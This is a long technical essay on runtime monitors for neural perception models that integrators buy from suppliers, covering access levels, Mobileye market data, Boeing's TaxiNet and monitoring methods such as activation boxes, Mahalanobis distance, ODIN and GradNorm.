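# Safety monitoring of bought-in perception models without access to their internals

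## Bought perception models, runtime monitors and the argument about access

A perception model interprets sensor data for a self-driving car, an autonomous aircraft or a robot. It takes in camera images, laser scans or radar returns and outputs a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead or the centreline of a runway. Most perception models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, and they sometimes make errors that testing did not reveal. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which run beside the model during operation and raise an alarm when its output is unreliable or danger is near. Many monitors do this by reading values inside the network. A company that bought the model from another firm may be unable to access those values, which limits the kinds of monitor it can use. How much safety it loses as a result is an open question.

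### From sensor data to action

An autonomous system repeats one cycle many times a second. A sensor takes a reading, software cleans it up, for instance by removing noise, and the perception model interprets the result. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering, braking or thrust. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a small system of this kind, which keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A camera photographs the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle it points at, and a simple controller steers it back. The steering changes the next photograph, so an early error can carry over into later estimates.

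The neural network in that cycle is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers would often prefer a simpler part, but for some tasks they have none. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with emergency braking. A laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle, but its signal does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. A car that stopped for everything would be of little use. A camera image contains the information needed to tell pedestrians from vehicles, but no simple rule about pixel values can extract it.

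The supplier is the company that trains and sells the learned component. The integrator is the company that builds it into a complete vehicle, aircraft or robot and must show that the whole system is safe.

Suppose an integrator makes a delivery vehicle and buys a camera unit for it. Ten times a second, the unit sends a list of the pedestrians and other objects in view, with a class, a box in the image, a distance and a confidence for each, for example "pedestrian, this box, 18 metres, 0.91". Detectors usually output all of these except the distance. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) defines a box by the coordinates of two opposite corners and gives confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A detector first proposes many boxes, then drops those with low confidence and removes duplicates. The camera unit does this filtering internally, so the integrator receives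 only the remaining boxes.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, name four ways the list can be wrong: the detector misses an object, reports one that does not exist, assigns the wrong class, or draws the box too large or too small. The camera unit can also report a wrong distance. A missed pedestrian is the hardest error to catch for anyone who has only the list. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring 3D object detectors, points out that a miss may leave no candidate detection at all, so there is no low confidence value to raise suspicion.

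### What the supplier may keep back

Developers train the camera unit's network on labelled images, such as street scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian. They normally set some of these images aside to test the finished network.

The network consists of layers of small computing steps called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image.

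Activations are the values that the neurons produce for a given image. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and receives inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the activation is 1. For inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −3.5, and the activation is 0. A real network computes many activations for each frame, and those of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Gradients are rates of change. With inputs 4 and 1, a small increase in the first input raises the neuron's output by half as much, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5. Across a whole network, gradients show how strongly each pixel affects the score for "pedestrian", or how a change in each weight would alter the network's error.

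### What a runtime monitor does

A monitor cannot compare a detector's output with the truth during operation because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, whether a pedestrian is really in the road is what the system has to determine. The monitor must therefore rely on indirect signs. It can compare the detector with another sensor, test the detector's output against physical knowledge (a pedestrian does not move at 100 km/h), look for objects that vanish from one frame to the next, or examine how the network arrived at its answer. Engineers can apply the first three checks to any perception software, but the last is specific to neural networks and is the only one that requires access to the internals.

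A monitor commonly reduces the signs it uses to a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many published monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the network's training data. Ferreira and colleagues prefer to judge monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. For the delivery vehicle, a frame counts as a failure when the list omits or seriously misdescribes a pedestrian.

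After an alarm, the vehicle can switch to a simpler component that engineers trust more, hand control to a person, or stop. Ferreira and colleagues find weaknesses in all three options. The simpler component is hard to design if it also has to locate pedestrians. A handover is dangerous when there is little time to react, and an emergency stop on a motorway may itself cause an accident.

A runtime monitor has little time to catch an error. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 1.4 metres between frames from a camera that records ten per second. If the monitor needs five frames to notice a missed pedestrian, the vehicle travels about 7 metres before braking begins.

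### What a monitor may read

Engineers sort monitors by the access they require.

| Kind of monitor | What it may read | With the camera unit |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The component's internals: weights, activations, gradients | Needs the supplier to open the network |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, without the power to change or retrain the network | Needs the unit to send out, say, one layer's activations with each list |
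| Data-box | Training or test data, but no internals | Needs the supplier's labelled street images |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and other signals in the system | Works from the image (if the unit passes it on), the list, the vehicle's speed and other sensors |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines several monitors, including two of these kinds, for an aircraft landing system that finds the runway by camera. One uses the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors to check that the flight is still within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. An integrator could build that monitor without access to the network's internals. Another uses values from the network's last layer before the output for each box the network detects, so an integrator without those values could not run it.

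Authors draw the boundaries differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define white-box access as full access to the system, including the ability to train it further, and grey-box access as any partial access. They put training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) uses "grey-box" more loosely, for tests that mix internal and external knowledge. The narrower meaning in the table fits studies such as *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, in which Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) read internal values from driving models without changing them.

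Data-box methods cause the most confusion. Sharifi and colleagues count them as black-box because they use no internal information from the model. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of methods for finding discrimination in software, counts methods that need the training data as white-box. A reader who sees only the label "black-box" could conclude that an integrator with no data can use a method that needs data. Data and internals are also separate matters to negotiate, since a supplier might share sample images but withhold the weights, or the reverse.

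Confidence scores raise a similar difficulty. Sharifi and colleagues list monitors that use the network's own confidence as white-box methods, together with ensembles, which are sets of networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, class confidence-based checks as output monitoring that needs no internal access. They are right about the camera unit, because its list includes confidence. If the supplier had left confidence out, it would be an internal value. But Schotschneider and colleagues also put Monte Carlo dropout in this group. This technique runs the network several times on one image with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. The integrator of a sealed camera unit cannot switch off its neurons, and so cannot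 use the technique unless the supplier builds it in. Whether a buyer can use a monitor depends on the product's interface, and the published label is only a first guide.

### Why alarms about rare failures are hard to trust

Engineers evaluate monitors with a few standard metrics. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of good frames on which it raises an alarm. All three change with the alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

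Suppose that the camera unit fails on 1 frame in 1,000, and that the integrator has a monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. In a million frames there are 1,000 failures, of which the monitor catches 950. There are also 999,000 good frames, and 5% of them, or 49,950, set off false alarms. The precision is therefore

950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 0.019.

About 1.9% of the alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. No vehicle could brake for each of them. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%, and there would still be a false alarm about every 105 seconds.

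AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common failures are. If half the frames in a test set were failures, the same monitor would have 95% precision and the same AUROC. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when the numbers of failures and non-failures differ greatly. That area is still measured on the test set, so an integrator also needs to estimate how often the component fails on the road.

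The calculation somewhat overstates the problem because it treats each frame separately. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for three suspicious frames in a row. The reduction would be smaller in practice than if false alarms were independent, because glare that disturbs one frame will probably disturb the next. With independence, the rate would fall from 5% to about 1 in 8,000. Waiting for the two extra frames also means that a vehicle at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres further before the monitor raises an alarm.

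### The argument about access

Sharifi and colleagues, who forecast danger from a component's outputs and the operating conditions, give missing access as one of their reasons for doing so. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Integrators often buy their perception models from suppliers.
2. The integrator receives neither the training data nor the weights, activations and gradients.
3. White-box monitors compute their scores from such internals, and engineers commonly use training data to set them up.
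4. The integrator therefore cannot build or run a white-box monitor.
5. The integrator must therefore use black-box monitors.

Whether integrators buy their perception models, and whether they receive the internals or the data, can vary with the company, the product and the contract. Sharifi and colleagues cite earlier publications for the claim that integrators outsource learned components, and largely infer the lack of access from it. The inference is plausible, but a contract can require a supplier to disclose what it built. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) also states in its introduction that access to a model's parameters or intermediate values is often unavailable in practice. Neither remark is a measurement of how often this happens. Sharifi and colleagues were not granted access to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed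 for taxiing aircraft, and worked with a smaller open-source version. Their experience may not apply to integrators, because they were researchers rather than paying customers.

Anyone can check the claim about what white-box monitors compute from by reading how a given monitor works, and it holds less uniformly than the argument suggests. *Outside the Box* (2019) presents a monitor that needs the network's values at chosen layers. Engineers build it by running labelled images through the trained network and recording those values for each class. They would typically use the original training images, but the method does not require them. An integrator with its own labelled images could build such a monitor without seeing the weights or the supplier's data, provided the camera unit output one layer's activations.

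So the step to "cannot build or run a white-box monitor" depends on the claim that the supplier releases nothing at all. Even if that claim is true, it does not follow that only black-box monitors are possible, because the supplier has the weights and the data. It can run a white-box monitor inside the camera unit and add the alarm to the list of outputs the integrator receives, though the integrator can test that alarm only from the outside.

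## What integrators receive from their suppliers

The argument about access starts from the claims that integrators often buy their perception models and that they then receive neither the internals nor the training data. The first claim is well supported for driver assistance in cars, though not by the publications that Sharifi and colleagues cite. Only a few first-hand accounts support the second.

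### How common bought-in perception is

Sharifi and colleagues write that companies often outsource the development of learned components, and cite two publications from 2023. One is Statista's market report *Artificial Intelligence*. Its listed contents cover the definition and revenue potential of AI, technology trends, uses in different industries, and funding and acquisitions, but include no measure of which companies build components for others.

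The other publication reports a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group of 1,240 respondents from organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, across 59 industries and 87 countries (BCG, 2023). Of these organisations, 78% relied heavily on AI tools from other companies, and 53% relied on them entirely. The figures cover AI tools of every sort, in a year when generative AI was spreading fast. They count a bank that subscribes to a chatbot the same as a carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector, so they do not show how many integrators outsource perception.

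Sales of driver-assistance chips give a rough idea of how many vehicles use bought-in perception. Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells carmakers a chip together with its own perception software. By Mobileye's count, manufacturers had built more than 230 million vehicles with its chips by the end of 2025. For most of these vehicles, the carmaker presumably bought the perception software as well as the chip.

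The head of Mobileye's Japanese subsidiary claims that the company supplies more than half of the world's driver-assistance systems, in Toyo Keizai's *｢後発の利を生かし､27年に北米でロボタクシーを走らせる｣､ADASの先駆者"モービルアイ"日本トップが語る自動運転戦略*. The company calculated that share from its annual chip sales and the number of cars produced with such systems, as of early 2026. The Chinese financial news item *Mobileye自动驾驶遇新挑战 AI芯片厂商抢占市场* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that Mobileye expects to equip about 40 million new cars this year, close to half of world production. It also reports that only about a fifth of the cars on sale have Mobileye's chips, which is hard to reconcile with the other figure. Older figures are closer to the larger share. Autocar's *How Mobileye persuaded Porsche to go hands-free* gives 34 million systems shipped in 2022 and global sales of 66 million cars, a ratio of about one half.

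Two other market figures are less useful for this purpose. CBINEWS's *中国汽车“狂飙”出海，谁在统治前视一体机市场？* (2026) covers a narrow market, the cars that Chinese brands exported in the first half of 2026. Mobileye supplied 45% of the chips in their standard front-camera units, and the two largest suppliers together supplied 80%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Shifts in ADAS and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) puts the combined share of five suppliers, among them Mobileye, Nvidia and Qualcomm, at 69% of the chips for driver assistance and autonomous driving. But a carmaker can buy an Nvidia chip and run a network that it trained itself, so chip shares don't measure how much perception is bought in.

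Roughly half of new cars seem to use perception from a single outside supplier, Mobileye, and other suppliers add to that share. The estimate relies on Mobileye's own numbers and mostly describes driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road. None of these figures covers aircraft or mobile robots, or shows how often the makers of driverless vehicles buy perception.

### What buyers report about access

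Interviews with practitioners can show what a buyer sees, which market shares cannot. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) held ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with participants from five companies: a telecommunications firm, a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a firm that optimises neural networks for small connected devices. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics who had worked on machine learning in industry. The team sorted 77 statements about runtime monitoring into themes and discussed them with thirteen researchers, three of whom had been interviewees.

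Four of the ten interviewees said they could see the model only as a black box, with no access to its inner states. Interviewee F, who develops and tests functions for automated driving, said this was "because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". When the system made an error, F's team could not tell whether classification, planning or execution was at fault, so the supplier's black box seems to have contained more than a perception model.

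The interviews show that at least one company working on automated driving had a supplier that withheld details, and that its engineers found monitors harder to specify as a result. How common this is can't be estimated from the interviews, because Heyn and colleagues chose participants for variety and relied on company contacts to suggest candidates. Even in a random sample of ten people, four positive answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share.

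The evidence for this explanation is even weaker, because F is the only interviewee Heyn and colleagues quote as blaming a supplier. The other three may have worked with networks their own companies trained. Heyn and colleagues still recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, though they say they know of no study of how such protection affects the ability to monitor a model.

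### Mobileye and Volkswagen

The car industry's best-known complaint about access concerns driving data, not model internals. In January 2023, Dirk Hilgenberg, then head of Volkswagen's software unit Cariad, told journalists that Volkswagen had founded the unit because of its contract with Mobileye, saying "we aren't having access". According to Autocar, the complaint was about data from Volkswagen's cars. Mobileye's cameras record roads and how people drive on them, and the company combines recordings from many carmakers' vehicles into a detailed map. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's founder and chief executive, replied that Volkswagen was free to download the same data and build whatever it liked.

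The two men were arguing about road data, not about the networks' weights, activations or labelled training images. The dispute is evidence that a large carmaker can be unhappy with its contract, but it does not show that Volkswagen wanted to build a white-box monitor and was unable to.

Guidehouse Insights' *Competition Heating Up In the Driver Assist Market*, an analysis from about 2022, reports that customers had to accept Mobileye's hardware and software as a black box, and that some were frustrated by how little they could change. Mobileye responded with a development kit called EyeQ Kit, which lets carmakers use the vision results in their own functions, such as highlighting pedestrians in a head-up display. Mobileye also lets carmakers run other functions on its newer chips. Carmakers can do both without seeing inside the networks.

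Carmakers have kept buying despite their frustration. Cariad announced a move to Qualcomm for a future platform, but within months Porsche, which also belongs to Volkswagen Group, chose Mobileye for hands-off driving. In January 2026, Mobileye announced an order from a large American carmaker and said it expected to deliver more than 19 million of its newer highway systems, including those for Volkswagen Group programmes.

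Mobileye has also published its own view of where the supplier's part should end. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The customization crossroads*, consider several places to divide sensing, planning and acting:

- If the supplier provides only part of the perception, the carmaker takes on a costly and risky development project.
- If the supplier does everything except the final actions, different brands drive too much alike.
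- A division between perception and planning looks natural, but perception is never perfect. The planning software must anticipate its errors, and the carmaker must revalidate that software whenever the perception changes.

They would instead split planning between the supplier and the carmaker. The supplier's software determines that the car must stop at a stop sign, and the carmaker decides whether it brakes late and hard or early and gently.

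Mobileye sells a product built on this division, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The observation that perception is imperfect is still sound, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. An integrator that builds on bought perception needs to know how that perception fails, and so needs more information from the supplier. Moving the dividing line into planning may also leave the integrator with less information, because the object list becomes an intermediate result within the supplier's software and the integrator sees it only if the supplier passes it on.

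### Whole driving models, open models and in-house models

Some suppliers, such as Wayve in Britain and Momenta in China, sell a learned model that covers driving from sensor data to planned path. Nvidia offers carmakers software for both perception and path planning. CFi.CN reports that carmakers are working with partners including Wayve and Qualcomm to develop such systems for expensive cars, while extending their mass-market programmes with Mobileye into the 2030s. One carmaker may therefore have learned components from several suppliers under separate terms.

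An end-to-end driving model may not output a list of detected objects. In one of Sharifi and colleagues' case studies, a network that follows Nvidia's Dave-2 design turns a camera image into a single steering angle. The buyer can check whether the steering is reasonable, but not whether the network detected a pedestrian. This also limits black-box monitors, because they have fewer outputs to examine.

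Comma.ai publishes the driving network used in its openpilot driver-assistance software, and Nvidia has released the weights of its Alpamayo driving model. Anyone who runs an open model like these on their own computer can read its activations and compute its gradients, though the training data may still be missing and a licence may forbid commercial use. Open models do little for an integrator that has already bought a sealed one. Separately trained networks produce different activations, so a monitor fitted to an open network will not work on the sealed one.

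Carmakers can also train their own perception models. Tesla used Mobileye's chip for its first Autopilot system and later replaced it with its own technology. ABI Research recalls that many observers expected other carmakers to bring such software in-house, and cites Mobileye's deal with the Indian carmaker Mahindra as a sign that suppliers can lead the change instead. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the service will compete with carmakers that buy Mobileye's self-driving system. Mobileye will have full access to the perception models in its own service because it trained them.

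### Boeing's TaxiNet

Boeing, which developed the aircraft-taxiing network TaxiNet for a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA, did not share it with Sharifi and colleagues. It did supply the network for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), two of whose five authors worked at Boeing. Boeing did not at first tell the university team which images had trained the network, so that the team would not know in advance where it was likely to fail.

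The team tested the network in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft had to get to within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. After the first experiments, Boeing disclosed the training parameters. The team then trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. In more than 4,000 runs, the copy met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

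Plots of the results showed problems in the dim early morning, at a runway intersection that hid the markings, and on clear afternoons. The team suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon problems, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, and the runs that had failed succeeded, so the errors came from the network and not from the steering controller.

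An integrator could do all of this with a sealed network, as long as it could run the network in a simulator. Repairing the network also took the original training settings, which the team used to train new versions on simulated images. The best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. An integrator without those settings could report the shadow problem to the supplier but would depend on the supplier to fix it.

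Boeing seems to have based its decisions on its relationship with each group, since there was no technical obstacle to sharing. Neither group was a paying customer.

### What a supplier can hand over

"Access" covers several separate items, and a contract can include some without the others. For the delivery vehicle's camera unit they are:

| Item | What it consists of | What the integrator can do with it |
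|---|---|---|
| Object list | Class, box and distance of each object | Plan the vehicle's path and check the list for implausible changes |
| Confidence scores | A number for each object, such as 0.91 | Treat low values as a warning |
| Raw sensor frames | The camera images | Check image quality or run a second detector |
| Test reports | Error rates, known weaknesses, certificates | Learn before deployment where to expect failures |
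| Compiled code | A program that runs the network on a particular chip | Try the network on its own images |
| Activations | Values from one or more layers for each frame | Run a grey-box monitor |
| Weights, with the network's structure | The complete trained network | Compute activations and gradients itself |
| Training data | Labelled street images | Compare new images with those the network learned from |

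The integrator of the camera unit receives the object list because its planning software needs it. Neither the interviews nor the market figures show how often buyers obtain the other items.

Confidence scores are of limited use to an integrator that does not know how often detections with a given score are correct. Five of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had difficulty defining metrics for monitoring, and relating a model's confidence to its correctness was a particular problem. If only 70% of the objects that a camera unit scores at 0.9 are real, the integrator should read 0.9 as 0.7. The integrator can measure this percentage on its own labelled images, or the supplier can provide it.

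A supplier may leave raw frames out of a unit's output for practical reasons rather than secrecy. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up about 6.2 megabytes. Sending ten of these a second takes 62 megabytes a second, while sending a list of 20 objects at 50 bytes each, at the same rate, takes only 10 kilobytes a second. A supplier that puts the camera and processor in one housing can send only the list and save the cost of a fast connection.

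Test reports also vary in what they cover. Mobileye (2026) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited the development process for its automatic emergency braking. The audit confirmed that the process conforms to ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. A carmaker can use the audit as evidence that Mobileye develops the system with care, but would still need its own tests to learn how often the system misses pedestrians at night on the roads where its customers drive.

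### Why suppliers withhold

Interviewee F did not say why the supplier withheld details, but the commercial motive is plain. Perception software is the supplier's product, and a customer with the weights could train the network further and stop paying for new versions. Autocar cites estimates by the bank Evercore ISI that Mobileye's more advanced SuperVision system brings in $1,000 to $2,000 per vehicle, compared with tens of dollars for the simple camera and chip. Evercore also thought that carmakers developing their own systems were possibly the biggest long-term threat to the business. Mobileye now plans to compete with some of its customers, which gives it another reason to guard its methods.

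Suppliers may also face legal limits on sharing their training data. Street images show faces and number plates, so privacy law restricts who may receive them. The supplier may have licensed some images from another company, or collected them from another carmaker's vehicles, on terms that do not let it pass them on.

Liability is a third concern. If an integrator retrains the network and the vehicle then hits someone, the two companies will dispute whose work caused the accident. A supplier may also hesitate to document known weaknesses, because the document could later appear in court. Even promising to provide activations creates a problem, because they change each time the supplier retrains the network, and the integrator then has to refit any monitor that uses them. A supplier that agreed to keep the activations stable could no longer improve its network freely.

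Suppliers also worry about attacks. Someone with the weights can compute gradients and use them to design a pattern that makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Keeping the weights secret makes such attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, because an attacker can buy a vehicle and search for a pattern by trial and error.

These reasons apply to some items much more than others. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold training images but a weak reason to withhold activations that the unit computes from the integrator's own camera. One layer's activations also reveal far less than the weights, although a determined customer could train an imitation of the model with enough of them. A supplier with good reason to withhold the weights and training data could therefore still agree to release activations, and a contract or law might require it to share more.

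### Secrecy and complexity

Interviewee F also called the network a black box because nobody could say why it behaved as it did. Full disclosure would not solve this problem. Engineers normally analyse software by dividing it into parts and tracing how a fault in one part leads to a failure of the whole. Knowing the weights does not let them divide a network this way, because a single neuron rarely has a function they can name.

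Researchers are still working out how to interpret networks far smaller than a commercial detector. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops methods for finding the parts of a network that produce its output. One test case is a TaxiNet model that takes images of 27 by 54 pixels and has eight filters, which are small pattern detectors. The model's small size is only weak evidence that networks are hard to interpret, because the paper's methods are meant to give explanations with mathematical guarantees, a stricter goal than most engineers would set.

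Many white-box monitors do not need an explanation of the network. The monitor in *Outside the Box*, for example, works the same way whether or not anyone knows what the neurons represent. Explaining to a safety assessor why the network missed a pedestrian is harder, and an integrator may be unable to do so even with the weights and the training data.

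## What white-box monitors need

White-box monitors differ in which internals they use and when they use them, so the argument that a buyer without internals can neither build nor run them may not apply to them all. Engineers build a monitor once, usually from many recorded images, and then run it on every frame. Anything needed only to build the monitor can stay with the supplier, if the supplier is willing to build it, but data the monitor reads on every frame must leave the camera unit unless the monitor runs inside it.

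### Recorded patterns and boxes

One family of monitors records the activations that familiar images produce and raises an alarm when a new image produces different ones. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to a single bit, 1 if it was above zero and 0 otherwise. They ran the training images through the trained classifier and, for each class, stored the bit patterns that correctly classified images produced in a layer near the output. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network chose. Engineers can relax this rule by setting a tolerance, the number of bits that may differ. With a tolerance of 1, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000.

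On handwritten digits, the classifier got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. With no tolerance, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of its alarms were correct. With a tolerance of 2, it raised an alarm on 0.6%, and 31.7% were correct. These figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the classifier's errors with no tolerance and about 16% with a tolerance of 2.

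The monitor in *Outside the Box* uses ranges instead of bits. Suppose that the camera unit also outputs two activations for each object it detects. An integrator could then build and run a box monitor as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled images of pedestrians.
2. Record the activations for each pedestrian, here (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.4).
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The first ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 0.9 to 1.4. Together, the two ranges form a box.
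4. At run time, let the network process a new image, in which it reports a pedestrian.
5. Read the activations for that object, here (0.9, 1.0).
6. Raise an alarm if either value is outside its range. The second value, 1.0, is within its range, but the first, 0.9, is well above 0.4, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Steps 2 and 5 fail with a sealed camera unit. The integrator can still show pedestrians to the unit but has no activations to record or compare. If the supplier provided the finished box, the integrator could skip the first three steps but still couldn't carry out step 5.

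The on-off monitor would have accepted this object. All four pairs of activations contain only positive numbers, so they share the pattern 11.

In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues add a small margin to every side of the box. With a margin of 0.1, the box extends from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first dimension and from 0.8 to 1.5 in the second, so an activation of (0.45, 1.0) no longer causes an alarm. *Outside the Box* groups each class's activations into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, so that the empty space between clusters counts as unfamiliar.

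Pattern and box monitors can run on activations alone, but some common additions require more, such as using gradients to choose which neurons to monitor. The 2018 pattern monitor's storage format can handle only about 200 neurons, so for larger layers its designers kept the neurons whose gradients indicated a strong influence on the chosen class. In the last layer before the output, this gradient is usually just the weight connecting the neuron to the class. An integrator without weights or gradients would have to ask the supplier which neurons matter, or store the patterns as plain arrays, as later researchers did.

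Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that no activation inside the box leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output, and then use the monitor to check that activations stay inside. The proof requires the weights of those layers, even though the monitor does not.

### Distances and densities

A box treats each neuron separately, so it accepts combinations that no recorded pedestrian came close to. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how neurons vary together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean activations μ of each class from the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how the neurons vary around those means. For a new image with activations a, the squared distance to a class is

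d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class and raises an alarm if it is too large.

For the three pedestrians above, the mean is about (0.3, 1.13). Each has a squared distance of 2, while the new object at (0.9, 1.0) has a squared distance of about 60. The point (0.4, 1.4), a corner of the box, has a squared distance of 5.3, which is further out than the recorded pedestrians because their high first values tended to go with low second ones. A real monitor would need far more than three examples, because a layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 separate variances and covariances to estimate.

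The method assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites this result as support for the assumption. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious in their 2023 tutorial. Under a Gaussian distribution, 99.7% of a neuron's values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 89%. A monitor designed for 0.3% false alarms per neuron could therefore produce up to 11%.

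A Gaussian mixture is more flexible because it sums several Gaussians with different means, covariances and weights. It raises an alarm when the combined density at a new activation is low. This suits a class whose activations form separate clusters, as those of pedestrians by day and by night might. The mixture has more parameters, so fitting it takes more images, but it needs the same access to recorded activations for fitting and live activations for monitoring.

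Lee and colleagues also tested two additions to the basic distance. In one experiment, the network had been trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers. The basic distance had an AUROC of 0.939. Combining distances from several layers raised it to 0.984. Using gradients to alter the image slightly before measuring the distance raised it to 0.983 on its own, and the two additions together raised it to 0.991. In this test, an integrator with activations from several layers but no gradients would therefore have got most of the benefit.

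The distance does not always work so well. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) applied it to a network with 1,000 classes and measured an average AUROC of only 0.62. They suspect that the large number of classes made the distributions hard to estimate.

### Scores that use gradients

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), starts from a classifier's output. A classifier computes a raw score z_i for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). These probabilities can be high for images that belong to none of the classes. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognises digits. For about 4,000 of them,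 the network assigned one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95.

ODIN divides each raw score by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It then changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest probability, and runs the network again on the altered image. The highest probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so a threshold on it separates the two groups better.

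The temperature step needs no access to internals if the component outputs all its class probabilities. Dividing the raw scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 3, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.68 and 0.32. The camera unit reports only the probability of the winning class, so its buyer cannot do this exactly.

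The pixel step requires the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and a way to feed the altered image back into the network. An integrator could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, and each would require another run of the network. Other methods need fewer runs, but still many, and their estimates are noisy. A camera unit with its lens and processor in one housing may not accept images from outside.

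Engineers also have to choose ε. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method tries 21 values on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and repeats the search for each kind of unfamiliar image. *Generalized ODIN* chooses ε using only familiar images. It also replaces the fixed temperature with a learned one, which an integrator cannot add to a finished network without further training.

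GradNorm, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses gradients with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. It measures how far the network's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. It then computes the gradient of that difference with respect to each weight and adds up the absolute values. The total is usually high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one. The method needs no labels or training data, although engineers still need some familiar images to set the threshold.

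Huang and colleagues got their best results with the weights of the last layer only, where the formula becomes simple. The gradient for the weight between neuron i and class j is a_i × (p_j − 1/C), where a_i is the neuron's activation. The total is therefore a product:

score = Σ |a_i| × Σ |p_j − 1/C|.

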